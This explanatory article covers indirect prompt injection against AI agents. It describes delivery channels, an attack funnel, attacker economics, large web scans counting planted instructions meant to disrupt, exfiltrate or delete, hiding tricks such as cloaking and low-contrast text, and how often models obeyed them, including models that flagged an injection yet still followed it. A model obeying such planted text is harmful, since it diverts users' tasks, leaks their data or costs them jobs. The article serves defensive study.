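# How attackers get content into an AI agent's field of view

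## How outside text reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, carries out a task in steps using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. People use agents to compare products, answer email, book travel and change code. Most of these jobs require the agent to read material that strangers wrote, and some strangers write it to influence the agent, for example to make it recommend a product, pass on private data or fail. Security researchers mostly study such attempts as indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in outside content so that a model reading the content obeys them.

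### Agents, tool calls and context

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, keeps track of its state over many turns, plans towards a goal, and changes its environment by calling tools or messaging other agents. A language model on its own only takes one input and produces one output.

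Tool calls connect the model to outside systems. A model produces only text, but the agent's developer gives it a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the output contains a request in that format, such as a search for hotels in Lisbon, ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces its next step from this longer input, and the loop repeats until it produces a final answer. Some tools only fetch information, while others send emails, make payments or delete files.

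An agent's whole field of view is its context, which is all the text the model can read at a given step: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the agent's own earlier steps and whatever the tools have returned. The web and most mailboxes are far too large to fit, so a retrieval step picks a few items to add. For the public hacking contest described in *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant that used retrieval in the harder levels. When the user asked about a project, a retriever searched the mailbox for the ten most relevant emails, and the model answered from those ten.

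### One stream of text

A model receives the user's request and a stranger's hotel review as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It passes every token through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces the problem to this uniformity, because nothing built into the mechanism separates instructions from data.

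Developers try to add the missing distinction by labeling some text as coming from the user and some as coming from a tool, and by training models to treat tool text as information that carries no authority. The labels help, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models do not reliably track them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

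In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind the form runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed text as an instruction. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model only predicts the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fix prompt injection as fully as programmers can fix SQL injection, and prefers to treat it as a "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. On this view, the sensible aim is to limit what a confused agent can do, for instance by keeping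 powerful tools away from a model while it reads strangers' text.

The LLMON work tries to close the gap by training models on a format that puts each instruction and each piece of data in its own typed, numbered block. The model should carry out an instruction only when an explicit call refers to it. This is a more principled way to label text than a written warning, but the model still learns to follow the format from examples, so the protection is weaker than the guarantee a database engine gives.

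### The first systematic account

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work on it mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and gave the first taxonomy and systematic analysis of it. Their central observation was that when an application retrieves outside text and has a model process it, this resembles running a stranger's code. The attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the application will later read, and doesn't need access to the model, the application or the user's account.

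This route into the context was described in the first months of chat assistants built into search engines and office software. The route is the same today, but agents have gained many more tools since then, so a successful instruction can now do more.

### Five steps from a stranger's text to an agent's action

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels in Lisbon and book the best one. Someone with an interest in one of the hotels has written a guest review that includes a request that AI systems rank that hotel first. Five things have to happen for the request to have any effect.

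The attacker's first task is placement, or getting the text onto the page. Outsiders can write to only a few parts of most sites. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on shopping agents, lets its attacker control reviews, their ratings and the descriptions that sellers supply, but not the user's request, the agent's software, the platform's servers or the payment system. Similarly, a reviewer on a hotel booking site controls only the review.

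In the next step, selection, the agent has to find the page and choose to read it. If it compares the hotels from a table of prices and star ratings without opening the reviews, the sentence never enters its context and has no effect.

Software then converts the page into the text, markup or image that the model receives. This step, called extraction, loses a lot of the content. A tool might keep only the first twenty reviews or cut a long page off halfway. It might also filter out suspicious passages.

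If the sentence reaches the model, the model may act on it or treat it as an odd remark in a review. The last step is the action, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent with a booking tool can reserve a room, while an agent without one can only put the hotel at the top of a list, and the user may still pick another. The harm in this example is minor, since the user only has a slightly worse holiday. The same five steps apply to an agent with access to a company mailbox, where the harm could be greater.

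An attack has to succeed at every step, so the number of surviving attempts drops quickly. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a contest that is a rare case where this drop was measured. Entrants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a message that its user had never requested. The main phase drew about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and 180,000 of those got past the contest's detectors. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails led the model to call the email tool, and about 3,000, less than 1% of all submissions, produced the right message to the right address.

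These proportions come from a contest, and a real attacker would see different ones. In half of the difficulty levels the assistant always read the attacker's email, which makes getting text selected look far easier than it is on the open web. Entrants also received feedback after every attempt and faced no penalty for failing. The models were Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Outside the contest, too, a high pass rate at one step is a poor predictor of success at the end.

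### False statements that need no instruction

A stranger can also mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. Suppose the review falsely says that the hotel has closed its noisy rooftop bar. If the agent believes this, it will do exactly what the user asked and still reach the wrong answer. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, researchers at Google DeepMind compare this sort of manipulated environment to altered traffic signs in front of a self-driving car.

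Researchers disagree about where injection ends and misinformation begins. The usual definition, also used in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), requires instructions embedded in untrusted content. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) instead counts outside content as an injection when it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In its example, an agent is settling a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims a refund of $1,074.99. The buyer has no authority over the amount, so the claim counts as an injection even if it contains no command. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would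 be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. Catching the lie would normally take independent evidence.

This test is preferable because useful documents contain many instructions that an agent should follow, such as the setup steps for a piece of software, so imperative wording is a poor sign of an attack. Also, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a defence that teaches a model to ignore commands in outside text may still let it accept a false claim as evidence. However, the test requires someone to specify who has authority over what. Their benchmark states this in every user request, but real users seldom do. For example, someone who asks for "the best hotel" has not said whether to trust guests, the hotel or the booking site about how noisy the rooms are.

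Planted instructions and false statements require different defenses. A planted instruction fails if the model doesn't follow instructions found in web pages, but the agent can catch a false statement only by checking it against a more reliable source.

### Push and pull channels

Delivery channels are the routes by which a stranger's text can enter an agent's context, and they differ in who initiates contact. In a pull channel, the attacker leaves the text somewhere to be found, such as in a web page, a review or a code package. In a push channel, the attacker sends it to a chosen person, for example in an email or a calendar invitation. Greshake and colleagues call these methods passive and active. They also list a route that fits neither category, in which the attacker tricks users into pasting the text into the model themselves.

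An attacker who plants text on a web page has no control over who reads it, while one who sends an email chooses the recipient, and the message arrives unless a spam filter stops it. Even then, the model may never see the email. In the contest levels with a retriever, an attacker's email could be left out because ten other emails in the mailbox matched the user's question better.

The division also bears on cost, but only loosely. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, calls an attack scalable when doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. Planted web pages are generally scalable, and so is bulk email, even though it is a push channel. An email researched for one recipient is not scalable. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that such effort pays only when the victim's expected value is high, so most people escape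 it. Herley wrote before software could research a person and draft a plausible message in seconds, so the cost gap between bulk and personal attacks has probably narrowed.

### What an attack has to earn

Attackers who want money need their average gain to exceed their average cost, however skilled they are. Herley insists that the average cover every attempt, including failures, and that the cost include finding victims and turning access into cash. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) illustrates this with passwords. Knowing the name of someone's dog may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

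For text aimed at AI agents, the same reasoning gives a simple model:

Expected return = Q × s × e × c × V, less the cost of placement and expected penalties.

The table uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. They could apply to a planted review that earns its author a commission on each booking it diverts.

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Relevant tasks that agents carry out | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 tasks |
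| s | Chance that the agent selects the item | 0.001 | 1,000 readings |
| e | Chance that the text survives extraction | 0.67 | 670 models receive it |
| c | Chance that the model complies | 0.01 | 6.7 actions |
| V | Value of one action to the attacker | $50 | about $335 |

A million tasks yield fewer than seven bookings. If placing the review costs $60 and there is a one-in-ten chance that the site closes an account worth $400, the attacker's expected cost is $100 and expected profit is $235.

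Because the factors multiply, cutting any one of them tenfold cuts the return tenfold, to about $33.50, and turns the $235 profit into a loss of $66.50. The result is the same whether a search engine makes the page ten times harder to find or a developer makes the model ten times less likely to obey. A defence can therefore be well worth having even if it doesn't completely block any attack. Its effect also depends on the attacker's margin. An attacker who expected $100,000 from the same $100 outlay would still profit after a tenfold cut, and would continue.

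Real values are hard to find for most of the factors. Researchers measure compliance most often, and Khodayari and colleagues found rates from about 0.2% to 8%, depending on the model and page format. V is easy to overestimate. Herley notes that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a stolen password is worth much less than the account balance. The $50 in the example has to be what the attacker keeps after cancellations and refunds.

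The calculation also treats the factors as independent, though they often are not. In the email contest, the AI model called the email tool for about 19% of the submissions that the detectors caught but only 4% of those that they missed. Emails that looked innocent enough to evade detection were also less effective at controlling the model. This link favours the defender, since a filter forces attackers to use weaker wording. Adaptation can also favour attackers, who may move to another channel when they find one expensive. A calculation for a single channel will miss this response, known as displacement. An average V also hides variation between targets. A sender who can pick out the few mailboxes that control large payments faces quite different odds from one who writes to everybody.

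The largest omission is motive. Khodayari and colleagues found web pages with instructions meant to disrupt AI systems, stop them from using the site's content, or make them reveal that they are bots. Many people who write such text aren't targeting a victim or selling anything. A site owner who adds a line to their own pages spends almost nothing on placement and may be satisfied if it works once in a thousand visits. Someone who wants to embarrass a company may need only one success. For these people V is not a sum of money, so a defence that makes an attack unprofitable gives them no particular reason to stop.

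## Instructions to AI systems found in web pages

Planted instructions are rare on the public web. The largest count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free monthly archive of web pages. That half held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

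### How the researchers counted

Khodayari and colleagues searched the archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They gathered a first set from earlier papers and security reports, then swapped verbs and nouns to produce variants. The phrases appeared 27,860 times, but more than half of the matches were harmless, because writers quote them in tutorials, documentation and news stories about prompt injection. To remove these, the researchers grouped matches with the same wording and position on the page. Two reviewers then judged the groups from the surrounding text and from sample pages opened in a browser. About 43% of the matches remained.

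The researchers did not apply this review to matches in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a web server sends ahead of a page. Browsers use headers without displaying them. The researchers accepted every header match as genuine, reasoning that such phrases have no technical purpose there. This rule is sensible, but 5,408 of the 12,075 instances (45%) depend on it.

The team also looked for examples in Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet. These bring the collection to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger collection is useful for studying what people write but not for measuring how common the practice is, because the team found the extra examples by searching for the phrases and had no count of the pages that lacked them. It is also skewed toward a single template, a sentence pattern in which only a few words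 vary, which appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts.

### Why a random page is a poor place to plant text

Suppose AI agents together read 100 million pages a day, chosen at random from the 1.2 billion in the sample. Any one page would be read about once every 12 days. If models obeyed planted text 3.9% of the time, the highest average Khodayari and colleagues measured for any page format, the page's author would wait about ten months for one success.

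The 100 million is an invented number. An attacker can partly make up for poor odds by filling more pages, and one who filled a thousand could expect about three successes a day. Even then, the text would often reach agents with the wrong task or tools. For example, an instruction to approve a refund would be useless to the attacker if it reached an agent looking up a recipe.

An individual user is also unlikely to be affected. An agent that read 20 random pages per task would encounter a planted instruction about once in 6,200 tasks and, at the same 3.9% compliance rate, would follow one about once in 159,000.

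Agents mostly follow search results and links, which tend to lead to well-known sites, where these instructions are even rarer than on pages chosen at random. Khodayari and colleagues sorted domains by popularity and found the lowest rates among the top 10,000 and a sharp increase beyond rank 100,000. Job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services were exceptions, with higher rates even on some popular sites. Part of the reason may be that job boards and shopping sites publish a lot of text supplied by outsiders. Banking and air travel sites had low rates.

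An attacker with a page on an obscure site must first get an agent to visit the page, and some try to do so by promoting it through search. Attackers can instead write on a site that agents already visit.

### Who writes the instructions, and why

Very few of the instructions in the archive arrived by that second route. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instances in Common Crawl, on their own pages. Another 17.6% came from third parties whose material a platform hosts, such as employers who post job advertisements, and only 1.8% came from users in places such as comment threads. The user-written instances, which are the closest match to the planted hotel review, were on 127 pages, or about one page in 9.4 million.

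Page counts also overstate how many people are involved. An operator who adds one line to a server's settings can attach that line to every page on the site. The operator-written instances came from 179 hosts, with an average of 42 affected pages each. Four of the ten most common templates in the combined collection each appeared on only one host.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the combined collection by aim. One text can have several aims, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

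| Aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random or endless output |
| Protect content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't copy this page or train on it |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Override, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise or cite this page |
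| Extract data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must carry both kinds of text, since 1,864 carry disruptive text and 1,795 carry protective text. A site owner who tells a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk, to return random numbers is trying to make the copied material worthless. This is hostile to the scraper's operator, but it's hard to call it an attack in the same sense as trying to steal a password.

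An instruction in a web page can hurt an ordinary user even when its author only wants to filter out spam. Some employers put text in job advertisements that identifies bots, to catch applicants who leave the application to an AI agent. If the agent follows this stranger's instruction, the applicant may lose the job.

Requests that would do serious damage are much rarer. Besides the 13 attempts to extract data, the collection holds 157 instances of commands meant for a computer's command line or database, such as orders to delete files. Khodayari and colleagues also counted 48 attempts to promote a job candidate to an AI system that screens applications, where a single success could be worth a lot to whoever wrote the instruction.

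Most people who put these instructions in web pages reuse other people's wording. The researchers sorted all the texts into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the instances. The security company Forcepoint saw similar repetition across domains, which its researchers took as a sign of organized tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Copying would explain the repetition equally well, since a site owner who dislikes scrapers can paste in a line recommended by another. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination.

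Today's texts are repetitive enough to filter easily, but an attacker can easily reword them. Of the instances, 99% are direct instructions to the model to abandon its task. The researchers found the texts by searching for phrases of this kind, so that figure is weak evidence of how subtle attackers are.

### Hidden text and how long it stays

People who open these pages seldom see the instructions. About 70% of the combined collection is in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments in the page's code, and structured data that sites supply for search engines. The remaining 4,608 instances are in ordinary page elements. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in a browser to check which instances were visible. They judged 2,703 hidden and 236 visible, while 1,583 had disappeared. Most of the others were on pages that failed to load. At least 87% of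 the collection was hidden from visitors.

The most common methods of hiding text were giving it a color close to its background, placing it underneath another element and placing it outside the visible part of the page. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1. Web accessibility guidelines set that ratio as a minimum for comfortable reading, so a person with good eyesight could read some of the text counted as hidden.

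Hidden text that addresses an AI system is a useful warning sign, because an honest author rarely needs to give readers white text on a white background. It isn't proof of bad intent, since a site owner with a message for scrapers has little reason to show it to human visitors.

To see how old the injections were, the team looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from the right date, 93% had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

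However, the method starts from pages that still had an injection in October 2025 and looks backward, so it leaves out any page whose owner had already removed one. The survival rate of newly planted text could be much lower. As a rough indication, the browser check in January found that 34% of the instances in ordinary page elements were gone about three months after the crawl, often because a listing had expired or someone had edited the page. Some of those sites may instead have shown the researchers' automated browser a different page.

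### How the form of a page changes what a model does

Whether hidden text reaches an agent depends on how the agent's software converts the page. A browser applies the style rules that turn text white or remove it from view, but many agents use a simpler tool that extracts the words and ignores the styling, so they receive the hidden text too.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, showed the effect with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Text extractors dropped the one in a code comment and the one in an image's description. They kept the other four as ordinary text, indistinguishable from the collection days. Human readers of the page could see only one of those four.

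Khodayari and colleagues measured how much a page's format affects whether models follow text planted in it. They drew 100 different planted texts from their collection, with one page for each, then gave every page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. In total there were 5,200 runs, 1,300 for each format. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted text instead of summarizing the page.

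| What the model received | Complied | Gave no usable answer | Complied, among runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the markup stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML, including tags, comments and scripts | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response, including HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The researchers' explanation is that HTML markup shows when text is hidden. A planted sentence appears with the code that makes it invisible, or with the symbols that mark it as a comment, and a model can detect these. Once the markup is stripped, the sentence looks like any other part of the page.

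The low compliance rates for HTML and raw responses are partly an artifact of how failed runs were scored. These formats are much longer than plain text, and many runs failed because the page was too long for the model's context. Every failure counted as a resisted attack because a model that produces no answer can't comply.

The last column of the table leaves out the failed runs to correct for this, and the gap barely narrows. The correction is probably too small, because small models failed more often on long pages and also complied most often. But even if models had complied in 8% of the failed HTML runs, which is the small models' rate on plain text, the HTML total would only reach about 2.7%. Snapshots are the cleaner comparison because few of those runs failed, and their compliance rate was still less than a third of the plain-text rate.

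Even so, the signs of hiding may explain only part of the difference. In a long HTML file, one sentence is a smaller part of what the model reads, which could make the model less likely to follow it even if nothing in the markup showed it was hidden. A snapshot can also leave out some hidden elements, so in some runs the model may never have received the instruction.

Plain text has the same problem. As Saxton's page showed, extraction removes comments and image descriptions, and it also removes headers. If some of the 100 texts were lost this way, the models obeyed more than 3.9% of the texts that reached them. The test measures extraction and compliance together, so a developer can't tell from these rates whether a model ignored the texts or never received them.

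Compliance also varied by model. The three smallest models produced 50 of the 81 cases of compliance. The two closed commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, complied in 0.6% of their runs and pointed out the planted text in about 25%, compared with 5% for the small models. In six runs, a model described the instruction as an injection but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

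These results can't show how often a planted text would take over an agent. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools to misuse, and Khodayari and colleagues say that other tasks could be more or less vulnerable. The planted texts were also mostly crude. Few of the people who wrote them seem to have tested them against a current model, so a determined attacker who ran such tests could expect better results.

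### What other searches found

In April 2026 Google published a scan of several monthly editions of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for familiar injection phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the matches, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, requests for AI systems to add context to a summary, attempts to win recommendations, and text meant to keep agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

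A few texts were meant to steal data or delete files, but most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

The same scan recorded a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Because Google gave no counts, this could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also did not say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive, which varies between two and three billion pages a month. The company expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, since agents can now do more for an attacker and automation makes attacks cheaper. This prediction is plausible, but a change over three months is weak evidence for it.

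A month earlier, *Fooling AI Agents*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, had given a more alarming account. It drew on data that the company's own systems collect, and described pages that try to make agents buy goods, donate or transfer money, as well as a scam page written to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. It concluded that attackers are actively using the technique.

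Unit 42's examples show that people make such attempts, but not that the attempts work. In the advertising case, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a real review system. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text aimed at agents' cryptocurrency payments.

In Unit 42's data, requests for irrelevant output were the most common at 28.6%, and data destruction made up 14.2%. The first figure fits the large share of disruptive text in the academic count. Unit 42 reports only percentages, without a total number of pages, so its figures can't show how likely an agent is to encounter such instructions.

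The two studies found very different rates of concealment. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the planted text was in plain view, compared with 8% of the instances in ordinary page elements that Khodayari and colleagues could still find in a live browser. Different definitions, including the strict contrast rule, probably explain part of the gap. A security company's telemetry may also cover a different mix of sites than a general archive does. A defense that only removes hidden text would miss more than a third of the cases in Unit 42's data.

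*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, searched 217 million responses from the September 2026 edition of Common Crawl. Headers addressed to AI systems came from 7,959 sites, nearly all of which used them to point agents to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

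Most of these headers would have no effect, because an agent receives them only if its page-fetching tool passes them on. Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found that ordinary jobs such as checking whether a site was online put headers into the context. The models did not act on the headers by default, but they obeyed them in 7 of 9 runs when the user told them to follow the site's directions. A careless request can therefore give strangers authority that the developer had tried to withhold.

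Even files written for AI systems rarely contain injections. Some sites publish an llms.txt file, a proposed standard for giving language models information about a site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of these files and found injections in a few. Signals Corps, the company for which Andrews studied headers, read the files of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

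Signals Corps sells security for AI agents, and Unit 42's article recommends several Palo Alto Networks products. Both companies gain if customers worry about injection, although Andrews's results are mostly reassuring. Google has mixed incentives because it must defend its own AI products and also wants people to trust them. The academic count is the best evidence of how common planted text is, because it gives the number of instances and the number of pages searched.

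### What these searches miss

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that block crawlers, so it contains little from the major social networks. Google has seen injections on social media but left them for a separate study. This gap makes the 1.8% share for user comments hard to interpret, because much of what people post online is on platforms the archive doesn't cover. Agents that work inside a customer's account or a company's internal system read pages that no public archive contains.

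A site can also show agents one page and everyone else another, a practice known as cloaking. Common Crawl's crawler would normally receive the harmless version. Andrews found 139 sites with a header that recorded whether the server classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. Some servers therefore already make the distinction that cloaking requires, though this doesn't show that the sites cloak their pages. An investigator could test for cloaking by requesting the same page as an ordinary browser and as a known agent, then comparing the results.

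Searches for known phrases can miss unusual wording, disguised text and languages other than English, so Khodayari and colleagues present their count as a lower bound. Their software also couldn't read text inside images, which matters for agents that work from screenshots. Kaspersky's *What is prompt injection?* describes an earlier search that also relied on well-known marker phrases, though it also covered the security company's collections of scam pages and emails.

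None of these searches can detect false statements, because a page with false information about a hotel's prices or a product's safety record contains no telltale phrase.

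## How search spam was made more expensive

Since the 1990s, spammers have targeted search results, which now lead agents to pages. Search engines repeatedly chose a sign of page quality, spammers learned to fake it cheaply, and the engines switched to signs that were more expensive to fake.

Search engine optimization (SEO) means shaping pages so that search engines rank them higher, and much of it is harmless, such as writing accurate titles. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines spam as any deliberate attempt to get a page a better ranking than its true value justifies. Many professional optimizers preferred a narrower definition that covered only attempts to appear in searches unrelated to the page. Under that definition, inflating the importance of a page on the right topic did not count as spam.

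### Repeated words and hidden text

Early search engines scored a page largely by its words. A common measure, TFIDF, multiplies a word's share of the page by its rarity in the whole collection. In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears in 4 of 40 documents, so the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for that word. The page's author can't change how rare "apple" is elsewhere, but can double the score to 4 by typing the word ten more times, which brings it to 16 words out of 40. This technique is called keyword stuffing, and it takes almost no effort.

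Pages stuffed with keywords look absurd to readers, so spammers gave the extra words the same color as the background. Cloaking hides the entire stuffed page from people. The server sends it only to the search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index. The server recognizes the crawler by its network address or by the name it sends with each request.

Search engines responded partly by giving less weight to the parts of a page that spammers abused most. For example, they came to discount or ignore the keywords that authors list in a page's code. This removed the reward for lying in those keywords, but it also discarded the ones that honest authors wrote. The engines needed evidence about a page that its author couldn't supply just by typing.

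### Links and link farms

Links from other people's pages looked like such evidence. PageRank, which Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin described with two colleagues in 1998, treats a link as a sign of importance. A link counts for more if it comes from an important page, and for less if that page has many other links. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula as:

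r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

Here r(p) is the score of page p, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on q, and N is the number of pages on the web. The constant α, usually 0.85, sets how much of a page's score passes along its links. The last term gives every page the same small score, even if no page links to it.

Link farms exploit that last term. A spammer creates many pages that all link to one target, and each passes on most of its small score. If the farm has 1,000 pages and the target links back to all of them, the formula gives the target about 460 times the score of an average page, even with no links from outside the farm.

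A farm's main costs are domain names and hosting. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina noted that farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier but became very common as those prices fell. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* argues that creating more content of any kind is free or nearly free, and that basing trust on scarcer things, such as domain names, only partly solves the problem.

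By August 2003 some spammers had reached the top of the PageRank rankings. Gyöngyi and colleagues took the 31 million sites in the index of AltaVista, then a major search engine, and divided them by PageRank into 20 groups. They checked a sample from each group by hand. The second-highest group held only 665 sites, yet almost 20% of its usable sample was spam. In the ninth and tenth groups, about half was spam.

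### Trust that starts from vetted sites

TrustRank, the method that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, changes who receives the free score. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, and it works in four steps:

1. Software ranks pages by how much of the web a reader could reach from them by following links.
2. A person inspects the top candidates and rejects any spam.
3. The approved pages, called seeds, share the entire starting score, and every other page starts at zero.
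4. In each round, every page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among its links, and the seeds receive the remaining 15%. The rounds continue until the scores settle.

Suppose the web has five pages. A university library and a travel guide link to each other. A new, honest hotel page links to the library, but no page links to it. A spam hotel page and a helper page link to each other. The library is the only seed.

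| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank after the guide links to the spam page |
|---|---|---|---|
| University library (seed) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Travel guide | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| New honest hotel page | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Spam hotel page | 0.20 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Spam helper page | 0.20 | 0 | 0.26 |

PageRank gives the spam page almost seven times the score of the legitimate new page, and more helper pages would raise it further. Under TrustRank, a thousand extra helpers would not raise the spam page's score, because no page with any trust links to the farm. The spammer needs a link from a page that already has some trust, and other people control those pages.

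The last column shows the effect of one such link. If the spammer posts a comment with a link on the travel guide, half of the trust that the guide passes on goes to the spam page. That trust then circulates between the two spam pages, which link nowhere else, and the spam page overtakes the library. The five-page example exaggerates the effect, since a real guide would divide its trust among far more links. Still, a spammer facing TrustRank would do better to pursue one good link than to build a larger farm.

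Spammers already had several ways to get good links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, so that honest sites link to them, but that also contain hidden links to spam. Other spammers bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. Both methods take more work or money than adding another page to a link farm, and the supply of well-linked expired domains is limited.

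For the test on AltaVista's index, a researcher inspected 1,250 sites and approved 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam and run by a clearly identifiable institution, such as a university, government body or company. The team then sorted all the sites into 20 groups again, this time by TrustRank. The top five groups contained almost no spam, and spam sites that had been in the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average.

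One of the researchers judged all the sites, so the results depend on the opinions of someone with a stake in the method. The test also used a snapshot of the web from before spammers had a reason to adapt to TrustRank, so it shows that trust separated existing spam from good sites well, but not how long it would continue to do so.

### Comments, thin pages and bought links

Comment sections were the easiest place to get a link from a trusted site, because anyone could post in them. In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft announced support for nofollow, a tag that marks a link search engines should not count. Blogging software began automatically adding it to links in comments. In the five-page example, adding nofollow to the guide's comment link would return the spam page's score to zero.

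The tag reduced the reward for spam comments but didn't make them harder to post. Spammers kept posting them because software could post them in bulk and some readers would still click the links.

Google's Panda update, released in February 2011, targeted sites with large amounts of shallow or copied text. It could lower the ranking of a whole site, so a publisher who added thousands of shallow pages risked getting fewer visitors on its good pages too. The Penguin update of April 2012 targeted sites that broke Google's rules, particularly by buying or exchanging links. A site that bought links could now lose its ranking as well as the money it had spent on them.

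Such penalties deter only people who have a ranking to lose. When a spammer promotes a scam through someone else's site, the site's owner bears most of the risk of a penalty.

### Breaking into reputable sites

*Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2011) measured how common it had become for hacked sites in Google's results to redirect searchers to online pharmacies. Each day for nine months in 2010 and 2011, the researchers collected the top 64 results for 218 drug-related searches. Their software then visited each result as if a searcher had clicked on it. About a third of the results were on such sites, which numbered more than 7,000.

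Many of these sites had no connection with medicine. The attackers' code used cloaking to show Google's crawler a page full of drug links and to send visitors from drug searches to a pharmacy. Everyone else, including the owner, saw the original site, so the owner had little reason to suspect anything. The median infection lasted 46 days, and 16% of the sites stayed infected throughout the study. Infections lasted longest on university sites and on sites with a high PageRank.

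The researchers took their search phrases from infected sites, starting with a query they chose because it returned many infections, so these figures don't describe Google searches in general. A comparison with searches for 9,000 drugs from a US government list suggested that the phrases covered the drug trade well.

The practice continued after Panda and Penguin, and fraudsters adapted quickly to each countermeasure. eWEEK reported on a follow-up study, covering almost four years to September 2013, in which redirection attacks rose to nearly 60% of results.

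Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) examined one such operation in *Juice*. They asked the owners of about 40 hacked websites for the malicious code and obtained a copy. The code let them identify the other sites in the same botnet, a network of hacked machines under one operator's control, and they tracked those sites for nine months from October 2011.

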